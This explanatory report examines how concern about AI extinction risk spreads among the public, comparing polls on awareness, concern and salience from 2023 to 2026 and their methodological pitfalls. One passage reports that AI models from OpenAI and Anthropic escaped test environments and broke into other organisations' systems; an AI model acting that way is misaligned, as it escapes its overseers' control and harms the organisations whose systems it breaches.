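# How concern about AI extinction risk spreads among the public and affects policy

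## What are salience and valence, and how did AI extinction risk become a public issue?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans. For years, mainly AI researchers and people on online forums discussed the idea, as Lichtenberg recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Since the end of 2022 it has reached newspapers, opinion polls and, by September 2026, the public remarks of US senators. Many people now tell pollsters that it worries them, yet few rank it among the issues that decide their vote. Public opinion researchers describe this gap by distinguishing the salience of an issue, meaning how much it matters to a person relative to other issues, from the valence of an attitude, meaning whether the person is for or against something.

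Existential risk includes extinction, but also futures in which people survive and permanently lose control to AI. Surveys often combine the two in one question. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at Nate Soares's March 2026 Harvard book talk for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording they took from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. You can't tell from an answer of 50% whether the person had in mind everyone dying or everyone living on under AI control.

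### Awareness, concern, salience and valence

Awareness is whether a person connects AI with human extinction, ideally measured before anyone has suggested the connection. Concern is how worried the person says they are when surveyed. Salience is how much an issue occupies people's attention and affects their political choices, compared with other issues. Valence is whether an attitude is positive or negative, regardless of its detail or strength. It has to be specified for a particular object, because the same person can oppose AI and support halting its development.

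A pollster asks Ellen, an invented voter, whether AI could one day kill everyone. She says it could and that this worries her. She dislikes AI, mostly because of her nephew's job hunt and the machine that now answers her bank's phone, and she would support a pause. In November she votes for a candidate who talks about grocery prices and also wants AI built as fast as possible. Her answers were honest. Her concern is high and her valence towards AI is negative, but the issue has almost no salience for her. Her awareness is uncertain because the pollster's question raised the idea. If he had asked an open question about what bothers her about AI, she might have mentioned only her nephew.

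Real polls show the same split. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 US voters whether AI extinction risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed, according to Kestin and Soares. But when Gallup asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in the category that includes AI, "advancement of computers/technology", according to *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay from an AI safety forum. The two figures come from different polls, and both predate the 2026 surge in attention. Still, it is easy to agree that something is a priority, whereas Gallup's question makes respondents weigh AI against prices, immigration and everything else on their minds.

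An AI pause is a temporary or conditional halt to the development of more powerful AI systems, and polls define it in different ways. The best-known proposal, from March 2023, was for six months and covered only the largest models. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* that 64% of 2,000 US adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. That pause has no end date and might last for decades, so someone could easily favour the six-month pause but not this one.

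### What the combinations mean for a politician

Salience and valence can vary separately, so there are four combinations. In the table, valence is the attitude to AI in general.

| | Voters dislike AI | Voters like AI |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Restricting AI wins votes and defending it loses them. Candidates of every party have a reason to compete over who would be stricter. | Building AI wins votes. A politician who proposes a pause has to change voters' minds first, or expect to pay at the next election. |
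| **Low salience** | Speeches against AI go down well and inaction is cheap. A politician can side with voters on the stage and with industry in committee, until a rival turns AI into an election issue. | Politicians have a free hand and a friendly audience. Companies, officials and party leaders settle policy, and few voters notice. |

*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* places Americans in the lower left, where valence is negative and salience is low. It estimates their net sentiment towards AI at −18 points, between fracking at −9 and race-aware college admissions at −23. The figure comes from a question about AI's effect on the country, which the essay concedes is not quite the same as approval. The essay concludes that salience is the bottleneck, so campaigners only need to make the public's existing dislike of AI count. It also argues that this dislike has some effect even while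 salience is low. A company that knows its industry is unpopular will expect that a state senator in a precarious seat may campaign against it, and may spend more on safety, or at least on public relations. This theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly analogy to oil companies in the 1990s and the trusts of Theodore Roosevelt's day.

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, come closest to being an AI issue that has moved from the lower left to the upper left. Lichtenberg reports that most people came to oppose them in February and March 2026. That summer, the governors of Texas (a Republican) and Pennsylvania (a Democrat), who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it. By September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the AI companies' worst case as both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the midterm elections.

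Anger at data centres is different from fear of extinction, and the policies it produces may do little about extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, notes in *AISN #78* that New York's governor ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centres. A company can put the same computers in another state and train the same model there. The forum essay suggests that everyday worries about jobs and surveillance could prepare people to care about extinction, but acknowledges that it does not argue for this. Until someone shows that they do, data centres, AI in general and extinction need to be placed in the grid separately.

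Some people fall in the right-hand column too. A comment under the same essay cites a 2024 Ipsos poll in which 80% of Chinese respondents agreed that products using AI excited them, compared with 34% of Americans. Where most people feel that way, a campaign that raised the salience of AI without changing its valence could speed up development.

### From ChatGPT to the autumn of 2026

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI became a subject of ordinary conversation. The first prominent call for a halt followed within four months. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. Fortune (2023) covered the letter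 on 29 March, when it had more than 1,100 signatories, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatories.

The Future of Life Institute called for a limited pause. Its staff explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. The letter itself covered propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", but did not contain the word "extinction".

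On 30 May 2023, a one-sentence statement urged the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement proposed no pause, law or treaty, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it.

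According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to make the worst risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. For a belief to be common knowledge, many people must hold it, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A researcher who privately feared extinction in 2022 might have kept quiet to avoid sounding odd, but a year later she could point out that Hinton had publicly voiced the same fear.

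The statement drew attention but does not seem to have held it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public, rates it the most successful effort of its kind so far but finds little evidence of lasting public interest, and doubts that talk of extinction can build a movement. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) had bet that it could in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups concerned with the problem. Their book argues that sufficiently capable AIs will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that humanity would lose the conflict. According to a reviewer at the blog Astral Codex Ten, moderates expect careful language to keep academia, industry and government listening, while MIRI thinks the public is sick of careful language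 and might act on a plain warning. The publisher bills the book as an instant New York Times bestseller, which suggests that it has found readers but does not show that it has started a movement.

On 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which made a stronger demand than the one of 2023. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, and the list crossed party lines more than the earlier ones had. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside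 Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

Even the signatories described what they had signed differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, contrasted this "global ban" with the temporary pause of 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. The text would forbid development until two conditions hold, so it counts as a conditional pause with no time limit.

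In April 2026 campaigners still thought that most people had never heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British non-profit ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was a "massive awareness gap". The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million.

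Attention then jumped. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow development. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on the social platform X. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) credits much of the effect to Evan Hubinger, the leader of a safety team at Anthropic, who backed Coxon in public and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

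Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. A very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million by Lichtenberg's count. These figures count views rather than people, and someone who scrolls past a warning may neither believe nor remember it, so they are evidence of exposure but only weak evidence of concern. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was due more to the political climate than to the argument, because by September a large part of the public already resented the industry over data centres and electricity bills. In the grid's terms, valence was already negative when the extinction warning spread. Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

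### The chain from awareness to policy

These events suggest a chain of cause and effect. People hear that AI might cause human extinction, and most form their attitude through social learning, adopting it from others rather than working through the technical case. If the issue then becomes more important to them relative to others, such as prices and health care, politicians have a reason to respond. Their action or inaction changes public opinion again.

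*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, a mother who was walking home from her children's elementary school when she saw posts on her phone by AI insiders warning of extinction. She stopped dead in the street. Hearing of the risk in this way is the first link in the chain, and ControlAI pays video creators to produce more such moments. The one-sentence statement of 2023 was aimed at the second link, people's attitude to the risk, by letting them see whom they would be agreeing with. Each link can fail while the others hold, and success at one is no evidence about the next. Ellen, for example, has heard of the risk and has an attitude to it, but it doesn't affect her vote.

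## How do pollsters measure awareness, concern and salience, and why do their numbers differ so much?

Finding out which link in that chain has failed requires measuring each one separately. Pollsters ask about AI extinction in at least six ways and get very different answers. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. A few days later, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, and only 4% picked AI, as Elsey and Moss (2023) report in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. Public opinion had hardly had time to change, but the two organisations had asked different questions.

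### Six kinds of question

The cleanest way to measure awareness is to ask about extinction without mentioning AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that publicizes such risks, asks Americans to list three events they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who writes AI, robots or computers counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague. In August 2026, 34% of 300 people met this standard.

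The method misses some people who know about the risk. A woman who has read a whole book about AI extinction, but thinks nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are more likely, fills her three lines with those and counts as unaware. The method also makes the connection easier to draw, because the pollster brings up extinction and the respondent only has to name AI. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) started with AI instead, recording 1,087 adults talking about it. Their most common worries were weak regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. The closest the published findings come to extinction is a remark by a few people that AI's own builders don't seem to feel in control.

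Some pollsters ask people to choose from a list that includes AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let Americans choose up to three of eleven causes of extinction, and 16% chose robots or AI. Seeing AI on the list probably makes people more likely to choose it. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in 2024 to name three causes in their own words, an estimated 9% mentioned AI, whereas about 17% had picked it from YouGov's British list the year before. Rethink Priorities suggests that people either don't think of AI unaided, or think of it but worry about looking silly until they see it listed as an acceptable answer.

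Respondents can also pick only three causes, so choosing one leaves less room for others. In YouGov's American poll, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. Republicans may have chosen AI more often because fewer of them had used a choice on climate change. Rethink Priorities suspects the same of voters for the right-wing party Reform UK, who mentioned climate change less and AI more than other Britons did.

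The concern scale is the most widely quoted measure. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The question is quick to answer and easy to repeat, but Elsey and Moss point out that people can interpret "concerned" differently. Some report how probable they think the outcome is, some how bad it would be, and some how anxious they feel. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million can truthfully answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so bad.

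Small changes in how a question describes the danger also affect the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". Around the same time, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. It is easier to agree that AI could potentially threaten survival than that it might end humanity, though differences between the two samples may explain part of the gap.

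A question about probability avoids the ambiguity of "concerned", but it needs a time frame. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but the question gave no time frame, so some of them may have been thinking of the distant future. Elsey and Moss, who did specify time frames, estimate that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

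Asking for a percentage instead of a phrase creates a different problem, because most people have never worked one out. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was around 1% but the median was around 15%, so a headline writer could choose either. Neither figure measures concern, since people can put the risk at 15% and not worry about it.

To measure salience, Gallup (2026) asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 1% a problem in the technology category, which includes AI. The question is especially unlikely to pick up concern about extinction, because the words "this country" and "today" steer people away from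 a worldwide danger that may be years off. The table also has no row for AI, so an answer about AI taking jobs could be counted under unemployment.

Asking for the top two issues sets a slightly lower bar. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% called it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, only about 2% did both. So about two thirds of the people who made AI a top issue did not say that extinction was likely. They presumably had other concerns, such as jobs, so a rise in the 6% could have nothing to do with extinction.

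### YouGov's redesign and the Rethink Priorities poll

YouGov first put its concern question to 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the open letter calling for a pause. It was the last of three questions, after one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that asked about the proposed pause and quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics on social media and in the press objected that the wording seemed to take for granted that AI could end humanity, and that the earlier questions might have primed respondents by bringing up a frightening idea just before the concern question.

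YouGov ran a new version from 7 to 11 April with 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions. The survey first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years, and how much this concerned respondents. It then introduced AI alongside eight other possible causes. Respondents rated how likely AI was to end humanity, and those who answered "impossible" did not get the question about concern.

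Ten per cent said it was impossible. Of all respondents, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, the same share as before.

This is good evidence that the critics had not found the main reason for the high number, but it does not show that wording and order have no effect. YouGov made all the changes at once, so one that raised concern could have cancelled out one that lowered it. With 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of about 3 points, the poll would also have missed a small effect. YouGov could have tested this better by randomly giving half of one sample the old version and half the new. It did randomly assign three wordings of the pause question, and support varied only between 57% and 61%.

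The 46% for AI is easier to interpret alongside the figures for the other eight causes. Two thirds of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about world war. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI. Alien invasion ranked lowest, at 25%, and one in ten respondents were concerned about all nine causes. Some of this may be agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Subtracting the 25% for alien invasion from the 46% for AI would be the wrong way to correct for it, because some people may really fear both. But many respondents will evidently express concern about a danger they have probably never spent much time worrying about.

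Naming a cause seems to raise concern. Before the poll mentioned any causes, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race, fewer than later said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. But the fallacy is about probability, and it isn't illogical to find a vivid danger more upsetting than a vague one. YouGov found a similar pattern in 2026. When it asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned, a smaller share than among either the liberals or the conservatives it asked about AI.

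Rethink Priorities ran its poll on 14 April 2023, partly to see whether YouGov's results would hold up with different questions. It asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on them and on society, rather than how concerned they were. It also asked them to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a list of five. The Observatory ran its unprompted question in the same month, so the table shows how much results can vary between polls taken at nearly the same time.

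| What Americans said in April 2023 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to end humanity, with no time limit | 44% | YouGov |
| Worry a fair amount or more about AI's negative effects in daily life | 28% | Elsey and Moss |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Elsey and Moss |
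| Name AI, unprompted, among three possible causes of extinction | 12% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | Elsey and Moss |
| AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | 4% | Elsey and Moss |

A person could consistently agree with the top two rows and none of the others. She might think AI could cause human extinction some day and find this concerning when a pollster mentions it, but consider nuclear war more likely and not think about any of it in her daily life.

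The low figures have weaknesses too. The 72% who worried little or not at all were asked about every harm from AI, including lost jobs, so few people can have been worrying daily about extinction. But Elsey and Moss did not ask about other subjects, and concede that they have nothing to compare this with. Most Americans might also say that they worry little about nuclear war from day to day. The 4% comes from a ranking, so it leaves out people who think AI is almost as dangerous as nuclear war. The low figures are still the better guide to whether voters will act, because respondents had to do more than agree with the pollster.

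### Descriptions, balance and "not sure"

Pollsters who ask about AI often have to explain what it is, and their explanation can affect the answers. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll put the figure at 48%. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine something hostile, and also notes that its own poll offered more answers between "good" and "harm". These differences may not fully explain the gap, because the polls also got different results on a question they worded almost identically. Asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 55% agreed in Monmouth's poll and 70% in Rethink Priorities'.

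Questions with balanced answer options reduce agreement bias. In September 2026 YouGov (2026) asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect", which gave respondents who wanted to please the interviewer no obvious answer to pick. On the July 2023 question about a global priority, they could simply say yes.

Polls also need an option for people without an opinion. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast 80,000 Hours that when Pew offers "Not sure" on questions about AI, sometimes around 20% choose it. This share depends more on the subject than on the people. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 2% were not sure whether they approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, but 29% of the same voters were not sure about his handling of AI policy. If a pollster removes the option, many of these people will pick an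 answer anyway, and their answers will look like firm opinions.

Readers usually can't check for priming. In its release for the 2025 list question, YouGov notes that the survey contained 66 other questions whose results it does not report. People outside YouGov therefore can't tell whether any of them were about killer robots or nuclear war.

### Who answers

To get a random sample, a pollster picks people by chance from a list that covers almost everyone, so that every adult has a known probability of being picked. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for money. Opt-in panels are much cheaper, and YouGov, Rethink Priorities and the Observatory all used them for the polls discussed here, with methods designed to make the volunteers resemble the public.

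YouGov makes its sample resemble the population partly by matching. It draws a random sample of people from a large census survey and looks for panel members who resemble them in age, race, education and so on. Then it weights the answers to correct the remaining differences. If young men make up 10% of the country but 5% of the sample, each young man's answer counts double. In YouGov's 2025 poll of 1,128 people, the weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one respondent counted almost a hundred times as much as another.

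Uneven weights make a sample less informative. A simple random sample of 1,128 people has a margin of error of at most 2.9 points, but YouGov reports 3.8 for its weighted sample of that size. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.851, which increases the margin by a factor of √(1 + 0.851²), or about 1.31. A simple random sample of about 650 people would have the same margin.

Rethink Priorities recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys and studies. It advertised its 2023 poll only as "A survey about current attitudes", so that people with a special interest in AI would not be especially likely to take it. It then analyzed the answers using a method called multilevel regression and poststratification. It used a statistical model to estimate how age, education, party and other traits relate to each answer, and predicted the answer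 for every combination of traits. It then averaged the predictions according to how common each combination is in the population.

These corrections can only deal with traits that the pollster has measured and included, and YouGov's weights leave out use of AI. In its April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. If YouGov's panel had ten percentage points too many frequent users and ten too few people who never use AI, the overall figure would be 2.6 points too high, however many panel members it interviewed. Web surveys could also understate concern, because they miss the roughly 7% of US adults who never go online, and Elsey and Moss found that people who seldom use the internet tend to be more concerned about AI.

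Inattentive respondents also affect the results. If a tenth of respondents click at random on a four-point concern scale, about half of them will choose "very" or "somewhat" concerned, which accounts for 5 percentage points of the total. In an open question, inattention tends to lower the figure for AI, since few careless respondents will type "AI". Rethink Priorities included two attention checks in its 2023 poll and kept 2,444 of 2,523 respondents in the analysis. The Observatory says some of its participants don't take every question seriously and some answers are contradictory.

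### Who pays

Advocacy groups commission many of the polls that campaigners quote. These groups include the Future of Life Institute and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a US group that favours stronger regulation of AI. They can hire the same firms and reach the same panels as a newspaper. Their influence comes from choosing the questions, the wording, the timing and which results to announce. A group that wants a pause in AI development has little reason to pay for a question on whether voters would accept slower medical research as a result, or to publicise the answer.

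This is a reason to read the full questionnaire, but not to dismiss the poll. Quinnipiac University has no campaign for a pause, yet its 73% is among the highest figures for concern. The Observatory wants awareness to rise and runs the survey that measures it, but it has asked the same question since December 2022, which limits its ability to sway the results.

### What a rise from 24% to 34% is worth

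Repeating a question in the same form is the best protection against most of these problems, because a constant bias cancels out when the results are compared. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys, lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's critical gaps. The Observatory's series is one of the few on extinction, so it matters how much we can conclude from its latest rise.

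If the 300 people were a random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% level would be

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) = 0.054,

or 5.4 percentage points. The true share would probably lie between 29% and 39%.

Awareness was 24% in the previous wave, in December 2025. Otto, who reported that wave for the Observatory, also gives a sample of 300, which makes its margin 4.8 points. The margin for the difference between two independent samples is the square root of the sum of their squared margins: √(5.4² + 4.8²) = 7.2. Awareness therefore almost certainly rose, by an estimated 10 points, with a range of about 3 to 17.

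The Observatory's surveys also suggest that awareness is now rising faster than in the previous two years, but they can't establish it. Awareness rose from 15% to 24% between April 2024 and December 2025, or 0.45 points a month, and has since risen by about 1.25 points a month. With 300 people in each wave, the difference between those rates is 0.8 points a month, give or take 1.1.

Even these margins are too narrow, because the formula works only when chance alone decides who takes part. The participants had signed up to Prolific, and the Observatory required only that they be adults living in the United States who spoke fluent English. The Observatory mentions no weighting. If it weighted its answers, with weights as uneven as YouGov's in 2025, the margin on the rise would grow from 7.2 points to 9.5, nearly as large as the rise itself.

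The level also looks doubtful. In Britain, fewer people mentioned AI in their own words than picked it from a list. In the United States, 16% chose AI from YouGov's list in August 2025, but 24% named it unprompted to the Observatory four months later. Some of that difference could be a real increase, and some could arise because the Observatory's respondents had three lines to fill while YouGov's chose about two causes each. Prolific's users may also hear more about AI than other Americans do. If that gap stayed constant, it would raise the level without affecting the 10-point rise. But if many people who work with AI joined the site between December and August, the number would have gone up without anyone changing their mind.

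## How many people fear AI extinction, and how much do they care?

The Existential Risk Observatory's unprompted question about causes of extinction and YouGov's concern question have both run for several years. Over the same period, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked a randomly recruited panel whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew's question isn't about extinction, but the answers show what people thought of AI in general.

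| | Name AI unprompted as a cause of extinction (Observatory) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | 38% |
| April 2023 | 12% | 46% | |
| Summer 2023 | | | 52% |
| November 2023 | | 43% | |
| April 2024 | 15% | | |
| August 2024 | | | 51% |
| Late 2024 | | 36% | |
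| March 2025 | | 37% | |
| June 2025 | | 43% | 50% |
| December 2025 | 24% | | |
| April 2026 | | 45% | |
| June 2026 | | | 52% |
| August 2026 | 34% | | |

Awareness rose in every wave, but with about 300 people per wave, the increase from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, and the increase from 7% to 12% only just exceeds its margin of error. The total rise of 27 points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so sampling chance can't explain it.

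Concern fell and then recovered. YouGov found that 46% of respondents were concerned in April 2023 and 43% that November, when the unconcerned slightly outnumbered the concerned. The British magazine New Humanist cites a YouGov figure of 39% for 2024, and MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reports 36% from a poll of 1,110 adults at the end of that year. YouGov (2025) then recorded a rise from 37% to 43% between March and June. In the most recent of these polls, of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 45% were concerned, 38% were not and 18% were unsure. The last two polls each have a margin of error of about 4 points, so a difference of more than about 5 points between two polls of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall to 36% and the recovery to 45% were both larger than that.

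Between the spring of 2023 and the spring of 2026, awareness roughly doubled while concern ended up where it had started. A woman who had never connected AI with extinction could still tell YouGov in 2023 that she was somewhat concerned, because the question mentioned both. If a friend later explains the argument to her and she starts naming AI without a prompt, awareness goes up but concern doesn't, since she was already among the 46%. The idea may have spread largely among people like her. To check this, a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions, several years apart.

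YouGov also moved its question from last of three to thirtieth among the published questions, so respondents answered it after rating their concern about a series of other harms from AI. Those harms might have made extinction seem remote, or made people more inclined to worry. Comparisons between 2023 and 2026 are therefore less reliable than they look.

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Most of the rise in concern about AI in general therefore happened before the Observatory recorded its largest increases in awareness.

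### The polls of September 2026

Every figure in the table predates Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Polls taken soon afterwards produced much higher numbers. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Futurism, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

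The majority depends on counting the people who chose "moderate", a natural answer for someone with no firm view. Without them, the figure is 37%, still well above the 22% who saw little or no risk. The word "could" is also a problem, because someone can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity and still expect that it won't.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, which add up to the widely quoted 73%. The 38% is more than double the share who were very concerned in YouGov's April poll. But Quinnipiac's respondents seem ready to say they are "very concerned" about AI whatever the danger, since 38% also said so in March, when Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about AI in general.

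It's also unclear what kind of threat they had in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Most warnings of extinction are based on the risk of AI systems escaping human control, so many of the 73% may have been worried about something else, such as a government or a terrorist using AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though such harm could fall far short of extinction.

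YouGov's old question, which it asked again that month, is the best guide to how much concern actually rose. YouGov found 61% of liberals concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives had barely moved. If liberals make up about three in ten adults and nobody else changed their minds, the national figure would have risen by nearly 6 points since 2023, to about 50%. If moderates moved as far as liberals did, it would be in the mid-fifties. Either figure would be the highest in the series but far below Quinnipiac's 73%. The wording of Quinnipiac's question therefore probably explains more of the gap between April's 45% and Quinnipiac's 73% than any change of mind does.

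Comparing single polls can even produce a trend in the wrong direction. In October 2025, 53% of Americans in a Yahoo/YouGov poll thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. About seven months later, 27% of the registered voters in The Argument's poll said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Someone comparing only these two results would conclude that fear had halved, during a period when the Observatory's measure of awareness was rising.

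The September warnings had less effect on how people saw AI in their own lives. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected the reverse, little changed from March. Other pollsters' questions also drew more negative than positive answers. In November, Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five recent surveys and found this in every one, though the size of each group varied, partly because many people choose a middle answer when offered one. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

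### Why so few make it a priority

Extinction ranks last even among the harms that people fear from AI. In an April 2026 survey, YouGov asked about fifteen other harms, and at least 65% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about each.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading fake video and audio | 63% | 81% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
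| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of society's biases | 37% | 65% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Twice as many people were very concerned about bias, the least worrying of the fifteen, as about extinction. People would rank the outcomes differently if they multiplied how bad each one is by its probability, since a small chance of everyone dying could outweigh a near-certainty of fake videos. Few people answer surveys that way. Familiar risks may worry them more, since they have probably seen a fake video and many know someone who is worried about their job.

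When YouGov gave Americans a list of possible causes of extinction in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 16% AI. A voter who fears extinction from AI is therefore likely to have several larger fears, even without counting everyday concerns such as grocery prices.

This helps to explain the result of The Argument's poll in May and June 2026, in which 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Even among those who thought AI extinction likely, fewer than one in ten did. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical as long as people don't see AI affecting their own lives. The poll offers some support for this. For most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation, but they made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI already affects most. Manufacturing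 is weak evidence, though, because Americans had watched machines replace factory workers for decades before ChatGPT and might have wanted to protect those jobs anyway.

The poll's headline said that these voters "don't care", but the results don't establish that. Someone who can choose only two issues may care a great deal about AI and still pick health care and the cost of living. She may also see no difference between the candidates on AI, so the issue wouldn't help her decide how to vote. Or she may never have meant much by "likely". A politician thinking of campaigning on AI needs to know which explanation is right, because he could win over voters who lack only a candidate who takes up the issue, but he would be wasting his time if they were just being polite to the pollster.

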